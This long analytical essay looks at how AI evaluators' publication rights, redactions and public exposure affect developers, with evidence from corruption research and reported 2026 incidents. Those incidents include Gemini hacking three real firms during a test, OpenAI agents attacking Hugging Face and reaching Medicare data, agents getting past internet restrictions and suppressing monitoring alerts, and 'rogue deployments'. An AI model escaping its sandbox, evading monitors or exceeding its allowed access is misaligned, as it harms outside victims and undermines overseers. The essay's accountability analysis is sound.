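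This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it can expose sources. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alarm, Apollo has to find other evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. Asking reveals that somebody talked, and OpenAI may soon work out who, because it chose which employees Apollo could meet. A newspaper can publish what a source told it without asking her employer to confirm it.

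OpenAI has also promised Apollo not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The promise is useful, but a record of an ignored alarm would probably be both unfavourable and confidential. OpenAI could truthfully give confidentiality as its reason for redacting it, and outsiders could not tell whether that was the only reason. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that limits on the published evidence could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

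Transluce has editorial control of its report but has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff will work with at least one such model. If that model deceived its users far more often than the released ones, Transluce could tell OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, but could not publish the result. Readers could easily mistake a good report on the released models for a good report on everything Transluce examined. Internal models are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, so this restriction removes much of the public benefit.

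The summer pilot's terms were the most restrictive in the table after those of Anthropic's lowest tier. METR and Redwood found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, according to METR's *Updates*, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything, although Reuters reports that they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Apollo and Transluce got better terms in November.

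### The October 2026 negotiations

In September Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. By October 8, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

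Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

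Anthropic's answer fits the terms it announced on October 15, which gave METR, but not SecureBio, the freedom to publish. OpenAI's answer is harder to reconcile with the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own. The pilot may have been an exception to OpenAI's standard practice, or the practice may have been newer than OpenAI's answer suggested.

Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after SecureBio's current review. SecureBio therefore has to write its review of Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons while Anthropic decides whether SecureBio has earned more freedom. A probation period for new evaluators is understandable, because newcomers are more likely to misread what they find or reveal something by accident, but Anthropic could catch those mistakes with a right to comment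 on drafts and does not need a right to approve them.

The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban would make leaks between competitors less likely, but an evaluator who fell out with her developer could not continue the work elsewhere, at least until the ban ended. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

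### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was the closest METR came to publishing as a newspaper does. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public, industry-wide report that no company had the right to approve. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small edits in response. Some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval to publish.

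Each company could still withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public, and METR mentioned these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

If companies can leave a study silently, its report can be distorted even if every sentence in it is accurate. For example, five developers might join a study and monitor 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 30% of what their agents do, for an average of 72%. If the developer with 30% coverage leaves, the average rises to 82.5%, and readers don't know that anyone is missing. Nothing public indicates that a company left the 2026 study, but its terms would have kept a departure hidden.

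METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. That need influenced the offer of a silent exit and discouraged METR from objecting to redactions unless the case was fairly serious. METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

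METR nevertheless stood by its conclusions. It thought the exercise had given it more editorial independence than earlier ones, and hoped that future assessments would follow clearer rules about disclosure. This defence has some merit. METR found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. Companies would be unlikely to want that conclusion published. A good newspaper editor would also cut a weak and irrelevant accusation, but it matters whether METR would have applied the same standard to praise.

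But the finding applied to the industry as a whole, so no company had to explain why its own agents were worse than a competitor's. By avoiding comparisons, METR kept its relationships intact but left out the information that would have put the most pressure on the worst performer.

### Which secrets justify a redaction

Griswold's remark about embarrassment suggests testing a redaction by asking what someone could do with the passage that she couldn't do without it. Redacting customer data easily passes this test, because a criminal could use the data against the customers, and readers can nearly always judge a developer's safety without knowing who the customers are.

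Legal advice is a harder case because a company can influence what counts as legal advice. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Google of training employees to copy lawyers into ordinary business messages so that the company could treat the messages as privileged. Google denied wrongdoing. If a developer's lawyer attends a meeting about an ignored alarm, the developer should be able to keep her advice about its liability confidential, but not the fact that staff ignored the alarm.

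Withholding working methods of attack can be justified, at least for a while. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It was one of the few times an American court has imposed a prior restraint on national-security grounds, and the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Software flaws can be kept secret for less time because, unlike the physics of a bomb, they can usually be fixed. Google's Project Zero, which searches for such flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one and then publishes the details.

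Evaluators could adopt a similar deadline. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws from the summer pilot that affected the safeguards it was using, which weakens the case for keeping the details secret. Other developers' monitoring may have the same flaws, which is a reason to warn those developers before publishing rather than keep the findings secret indefinitely.

Trade secrets cause the most trouble, because facts that would help a competitor can also matter for assessing risk. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending about 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewing employees. Most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR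 had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it removed information that could accelerate other developers.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drove the speedup would show others how to go faster and so worsen the danger METR was worried about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

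McCandlish's argument is serious. If a particular way of using AI agents has doubled the pace of research, publishing the method could speed up every competitor. But this is a much stronger reason to redact the method than to redact the size of the speedup. A competitor that learns Anthropic is moving twice as fast still has to find out how. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the speedup. Those estimates might show which kinds of research benefit most, so some of these cuts may have been justified too. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it also had a financial reason to make them.

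### Whether a notice is enough

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and to say whether important findings depended on the redacted material. It went further and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly how much they had to take on trust, which they could not have learned from the summary of OpenAI's summer pilot.

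Readers still could not check METR's reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the speedup from continuing, but that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Readers need that analysis more than almost anything else in the study if they want to know whether research will be three or four times as fast next year. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

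Cotra (2026) makes a similar argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks people talk too readily about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety when nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can report that a company's books are in order without publishing every invoice, because other accountants agree on what that means. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement, and they will struggle to reach one if each works from evidence the others can't see.

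A redaction notice, like a refusal to admit evaluators, is weaker evidence of a problem when honest companies also have reasons to redact. Suppose a fifth of reports concern a developer with a serious problem, and nine in ten of those developers redact important evidence. If six in ten of the other developers also do so to protect trade secrets, a report with a notice has only a 27% chance of concerning a developer with a serious problem. If only one in ten of the others do so, the chance is 69%. Narrow redaction rules therefore make notices more useful, because they give honest companies fewer reasons to cut important evidence. Anthropic's highest tier has such rules, but they did not apply to the November study, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. McCandlish described that study as separate from the embedded evaluations.

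A company can also withhold evidence by summarising it. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, it found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. METR's March review of a different report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, did cover the redactions because Anthropic had given METR an unredacted version (METR, 2026).

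Anthropic's August report shows how much a summary can hide. The public version put the acceleration from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. A notice about redactions would not have revealed the difference between the public and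 private versions. Readers learned of it because METR had read both and could publish what it found.

Sometimes a company can publish the evidence itself. When outside researchers studied how people use Claude, Anthropic reviewed their drafts for accuracy and asked for corrections to descriptions of the method. It then released the exact outputs the researchers had used, so anyone who suspected that Anthropic had influenced their conclusions could repeat the analysis. Anthropic had designed the tool that produced those outputs to protect users' privacy, so the outputs were much safer to release than the secrets behind a research speedup.

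When publishing the full text would be dangerous, someone other than the developer could read it and decide whether each redaction was necessary. American judges can already do this when an agency withholds government records. Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee may be able to get a problem fixed, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it lacks a judge's independence. METR can challenge Anthropic's redactions in public, but it cannot prove it is right without revealing the redacted content.

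Redactions could also expire. A roadmap for faster AI research might be valuable to competitors today and obsolete in a year, but the evidence would still help outsiders judge whether METR had been right. McCandlish said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of its November redactions. Anthropic could agree to release the redacted passages on a set date and to give a new reason for any it wanted to keep secret longer.

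## What happens after exposure

Even an unredacted report may change nothing. Walter Lippmann expected the press to move on to another subject before the public could act. To test whether publication changes conduct, researchers need to compare people who were exposed with similar people who were not. Economists have found a few situations in which chance, or something close to it, made that comparison possible.

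### Random audits in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each town, checking accounts, building works and public services. In São Francisco do Conde, in Bahia, they found that the town had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor had no construction experience, paid another firm R$1.8 million to do the work, and gave the mayor's family an apartment. The government sent each report to prosecutors and the town's legislature, and released a summary to the media.

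In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan used the timing of these audits to study the October 2004 municipal elections. In 373 of the towns, the mayor could stand for a second term. The government published its findings on 205 of these towns before the election and on the other 168 afterwards. Because a lottery set the order, the 168 towns show how mayors with similar records fared when voters had not yet seen the evidence.

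On average, mayors whose reports came out before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win, but the standard error was 5.3 points, so the gap could easily be chance. This average combines mayors who turned out worse than voters expected with those who turned out better, so Ferraz and Finan counted the violations in each report, such as rigged contracts, missing money and inflated invoices. Publication reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points if the report listed two violations, and by almost 14 points if it listed three. If each further violation reduced the chance by the same amount, publishing a report with one violation had no effect, presumably because voters had already assumed about that much corruption.

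Local radio made the effect larger in both directions. In a town with one AM station, a report of two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Few Brazilians outside the largest cities read newspapers, but many listened to local call-in shows about public services. Political rivals also spread the findings. In Viçosa, Alagoas, a challenger showed the audit report on a large screen in the town centre and won by 200 votes.

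The radio result is less secure. The lottery determined when each report came out, but not which towns had a radio station. About 100 of the 373 towns (27%) had one, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Ferraz and Finan got similar results after controlling for education, population, political competition and other media, which makes it less likely that such differences explain the result but doesn't rule it out.

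An election defeat also does not prove that the next mayor steals less. A 2018 study by Ferraz, Finan and Eric Avis found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. They attributed most of the reduction to consequences other than losing elections, such as the risk of prosecution. Publishing the audits may therefore have removed some corrupt mayors but discouraged corruption less than sending them to prosecutors did.

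Other attempts to inform voters have been less successful. In 2019 Thad Dunning and colleagues combined the results of coordinated field experiments in countries including Brazil, Mexico and Uganda, in which researchers gave voters facts about their politicians' performance. Overall, the information did not change how people voted. The results might differ because a radio broadcast reaches the mayor's supporters and opponents together, while a voter who reads a leaflet at home cannot tell how many neighbours have read it. The content of the messages, or how much voters trusted whoever sent them, could also explain the difference.

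### School grants in Uganda

In the mid-1990s, Ugandan primary schools received only about a fifth of the grants the central government intended for them. Local officials kept the rest or spent it on political patronage. From the end of 1997, national newspapers printed the amount and date of each transfer to the districts, so head teachers could find out when money had arrived and ask for their school's share. *The Power of Information* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) reports that the diverted share fell from 80% in 1995 to less than 20% in 2001.

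Many other things changed in Uganda during those six years, so Reinikka and Svensson also compared schools by their distance from the nearest newspaper outlet. Head teachers close to an outlet knew more about the grant rules and the timing of payments. Once the campaign began, their schools also received a significantly larger share of what the government owed them. This design has a weakness, because a school near a newspaper outlet is probably also near a town, a road and a district office. Comparing each school with itself over time removes lasting differences of this kind, but not the effect of any other reform that might have helped well-connected schools more.

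The estimated effect is also far smaller than the headline figures. A fall in diversion from 80% to 20% would quadruple the share of their entitlement that schools received, but Ferraz and Finan cite the result as a 13% increase in that share. Although the campaign may have achieved more than 13%, because the comparison by distance misses any benefit that remote and well-connected schools shared, the full improvement cannot safely be credited to newspapers.

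Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, argued that other policies and reforms explained part of the improvement and that the campaign's effect had weakened over time. He also calculated that the real value of the diverted money fell by only 12% over six years. The diverted share could still have fallen dramatically if the grants grew. Suppose officials initially took 80 out of grants of 100. After a 12% reduction, they would take about 70. If that was 20% of the new total, the grants must have grown to about 350, and the amount reaching schools must have risen from 20 to 280.

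By those rounded figures, the campaign did little to make officials honest, but schools gained a great deal. Hubbard's figure doesn't show how much officials would have taken from the larger budget if nobody had published the amounts, so it can't establish how much credit the newspapers deserve. *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, a later replication, confirmed that the campaign reduced diversion and increased enrolment, although the enrolment result depended on an improved measure. It did not support the original claim that pupils also learned more.

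### American newspapers

A local newspaper has more reason to cover a member of Congress if she represents most of its readers. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), Snyder and Strömberg used this to study what happens when coverage is thin for reasons unrelated to the politician. They measured "congruence", the fit between newspaper markets and congressional districts. For each newspaper sold in a county, they multiplied its share of the county's newspaper sales by the share of its readers who lived in the congressional district, then added up the results.

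Suppose one newspaper sells 80% of the copies in a county and has 90% of its readers in the district. A second sells the other 20% and has 10% of its readers there. Congruence is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If a big-city newspaper with only 15% of its readers in the district accounted for all newspaper sales in the county, congruence would be 0.15, and the paper's editor would have little reason to follow the work of the district's representative.

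Where the fit was poor, voters were less likely to remember their representative's name and less able to describe or rate her. Representatives with less coverage did less for their constituents. They testified at fewer congressional hearings and voted with their party more often, and their areas received less federal money.

District boundaries are not random either. The Harvard blog post *Information and accountability* notes that the fit can be poor in big cities, near state borders and in gerrymandered areas, whose politics may differ for other reasons. The results also concern effort more than honesty. Press coverage may encourage a representative to obtain money for a local bridge that nobody needs, at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere. Coverage also seems to matter only when representatives risk losing their seats. Research on local television found that better-covered representatives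 voted more in line with their constituents' preferences, but only in highly competitive districts.

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) studied local facilities of listed companies, such as factories, before and after a local newspaper closed. Violations of the law rose by 1.1% afterward, and penalties rose by 15.2%. If both figures apply to the same facilities, the average penalty per violation rose by about 14%, so the severity of violations increased much more than their number.

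Heese's explanation, in an article excerpted by Talking Biz News, is that a company can pay the regulator's penalty without any effect on its reputation if the local media do not publicize it. This applies Bentham's argument about publicity to factory managers. It also suggests that the mere possibility of a story restrains companies, since most facilities never appear in the news.

The main weakness of the study by Heese and colleagues is that it could count only violations that regulators caught. If reporters used to alert regulators, regulators would catch fewer violations after a newspaper closed, and the real increase in misconduct would be larger than 1.1%. The study could also overstate the effect of closures, because newspapers often close in declining towns, where struggling companies may break rules anyway. But Heese and colleagues found that local economic conditions, the local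 level of fraud and the condition of the companies did not drive their results.

### An audience with a penalty

In all these cases, somebody wanted a change in behaviour and had a way to get it. Brazilian voters could remove a mayor, and prosecutors could charge him. A Ugandan head teacher knew the district had received money and could ask for it. A factory's neighbours and customers could damage its reputation. The UN inspectors in Iraq also published good evidence, but the people it might have persuaded did not control the decision to invade.

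The Brazilian results also show that an audience responds to the difference between what it learns and what it already believed. Voters who assumed their mayor was stealing did not punish him when they learned he had stolen an ordinary amount. If the public comes to expect AI systems to escape their tests, the next report of an escape may do a developer little harm, even if the escape is serious.

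AI developers are also not elected. Customers can leave and employees can resign, but most of the people a developer puts at risk have no dealings with it. They depend on a regulator, prosecutor, court or legislature to penalize the developer, and each of these needs facts it can use.

### Companies named in a face-analysis audit

The best early test of exposure in AI involved software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates and named the companies.

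*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test later that year and added two companies the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| | Named in the first audit | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
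| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for this group fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos also had much higher error rates than the named companies across everyone in the photographs, at 8.66% and 6.60% respectively.

This comes close to the result that would count against Lippmann, in which exposed organisations change and similar unexposed ones do not. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in the first round, so those two might have been improving quickly from an even worse start. The named companies might already have been preparing better versions when the audit appeared. They also knew how the researchers would test them again, so they had a reason to improve on that test in particular.

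The conditions for correction were also unusually favourable. The audit published an error rate for each company, which customers could compare with a competitor's and engineers could lower without delaying anything important. Amazon, which the first audit did not cover, could have read it and tested its own product, but its customers had no published error rate to complain about.

### Google and the Gemini breaches

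In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test run by the Israeli firm Irregular. Gemini's task was to retrieve data from an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one, and the internet connection had been left open. In one run it guessed passwords until it got in, and in two others it used login details it found in public code repositories.

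According to ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, after the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Google said nothing in public until the *Wall Street Journal* sent it questions in September. It then confirmed the breaches but argued that it had not needed to disclose them, because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. Google's vice president of security engineering said that the model had "acted appropriately".

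A testing firm found the facts and a newspaper made them public. The newspaper probably prompted Google's confirmation, since Google had stayed silent for about seven weeks and spoke when reporters asked. The repairs cannot be confidently attributed to the newspaper, because Irregular said it had fixed all the known problems on its side weeks earlier. Irregular also said it had contacted the affected companies as part of its investigation. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google had notified the authorities.

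The private route therefore got a specific fault fixed, which it usually does well. But customers, and other companies whose names might turn up in a test, had no way to learn of the danger. Google defended its silence after the story appeared, so there is little reason to think publication changed its view of what it should disclose.

### OpenAI's notice to Australia

On June 18, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

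OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. He apologised and said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Kwon accepted that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

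The facts in this case came from OpenAI, and the victim had missed the intrusion. But OpenAI was looking for such incidents because of the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had noticed and been the first to disclose. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

OpenAI also changed how it notifies victims. Kwon said it would now contact them even before it fully understood what had happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, in the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI also told the inquiry that it was monitoring models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounded if they used the internet in ways they were not supposed to.

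The drop in notice time from 84 days to two is the clearest change in conduct after any of the 2026 disclosures. Anger in Australia probably caused some of it, since the faster notice followed Albanese's announcement. But the new monitoring that OpenAI introduced after earlier incidents also made it possible to detect the breach sooner. The Australian publicity cannot explain OpenAI's framework for disclosing such incidents, which the company published on September 16, before Albanese spoke. The evidence is also limited to one fast notice, and the report of it comes from OpenAI.

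Australia's government had leverage over OpenAI because it was investigating whether the breach had broken the law and considering mandatory reporting of AI security incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome such a rule. A legal deadline would still matter, because Kwon's new policy takes effect only after OpenAI has found a breach and decided that it counts as one.

### The federal inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, after the *New York Post* broke the story. A person with knowledge of the inquiry said the agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a *New York Times* report reprinted by The Indian Express. By that account, neither the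 press nor the summer's disclosures started the inquiry, though the disclosures may have given the FTC more to investigate.

The FTC also planned to compel testimony from METR, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says*. A regulator could therefore learn what an evaluator knows, even if a developer had redacted it from the public report. That would make redactions less useful to a developer with something to hide. It could also make developers more careful about what they show evaluators, including those whose only worry is that a regulator might misread a document.

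On September 9 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and asked for answers by October 1. His letter relied on findings that METR and Redwood had published two weeks earlier. In it he also complained about OpenAI's redactions and pointed out that the investigators could not query the model behind most of the attack.

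Hawley went further than his source when he wrote in his letter that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the investigators had not determined when OpenAI found out. OpenAI's own account that staff noticed a message board in May gives his charge some support, but a reader of the letter could easily think the evaluators had concluded that OpenAI knew and let the tests continue.

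A letter from a senator is a weak penalty. When House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by August 24, it provided only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar complained that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. OpenAI answered the senators' inquiries by saying it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company can thus cite a voluntary disclosure as a reason to disclose nothing more. Congress could issue subpoenas or pass a law, but it has seldom managed to regulate technology companies.

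### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had stronger legal powers. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and sued on November 16. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance, and of misleading consumers about how safely it tested them. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

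Bonta's office calls the attack one of at least 80 incidents and says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about them. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and notified the organisations affected, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

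The case would hardly exist without disclosures from several organizations. Hugging Face revealed the intrusion, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and METR and Redwood described how the agents had cooperated. Bonta also used OpenAI's later admissions, including its report in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Hugging Face has the strongest claim to credit, because it went public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

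OpenAI's complaint about being singled out deserves more attention than a company's reply to a lawsuit usually does. Prosecutors can use whatever a developer publishes about its failures, so the developer may decide to publish less. Suppose an incident costs a company four times as much in lawsuits and lost business if somebody else exposes it as it does if the company admits it. The company then does better by hiding the incident whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. Kwon's admission about the Medicare breach suggests the chance is sometimes very low.

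A legislature could change this calculation by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself, or by being more lenient when an incident is reported promptly. Reporters and evaluators change it by making exposure more likely. In the example, if they raise the chance of exposure from 10% to 40%, the expected loss from hiding the incident rises from 4 to 16, and the company is better off confessing. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies disclosed some of their agents' breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them.

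Google's experience partly supports the worry. It kept quiet about three breaches, and as of November 16 no state had sued it over them, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI was the first by any state over the cyberattacks. But the incidents differed greatly in scale. Gemini broke into three companies by mistake during a flawed test, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together for more than two days. Days before California sued, the advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Google, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, seeking a halt to further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

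Florida's attorney general sought an injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted it, OpenAI would need an outside evaluator to continue its main business, a far greater penalty than the fines in the Illinois audit law.

### The training pauses

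OpenAI also paused some of its own work, a bigger sacrifice than apologizing. In August it announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. By then the public had known of the Hugging Face attack for more than a month, and customers, senators and state attorneys general were asking what OpenAI would do. This pressure plausibly contributed to the pauses. But OpenAI had just found its own agents attacking outsiders, which was good reason to stop even if nobody else had known, and there is no similar case that stayed secret to compare it with.

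The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would stop training, testing and running its most capable models wherever they could use software tools, with some exceptions. News agencies gave different reasons for the decision. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced it to an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to the discovery that agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

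OpenAI itself disclosed the facts in both accounts. If the first is right, the company noticed a failure, stopped the affected run and then told the public, so exposure cannot have caused the initial response. If the second is right, the review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack led to the pause, and outsiders deserve some indirect credit. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) noted that late that month OpenAI also delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns. That decision followed internal tests.

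Outsiders have had less influence over when a pause ends. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the decision rests with the company that loses money while it waits. OpenAI has agreed to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run, but METR has no power to stop that run.
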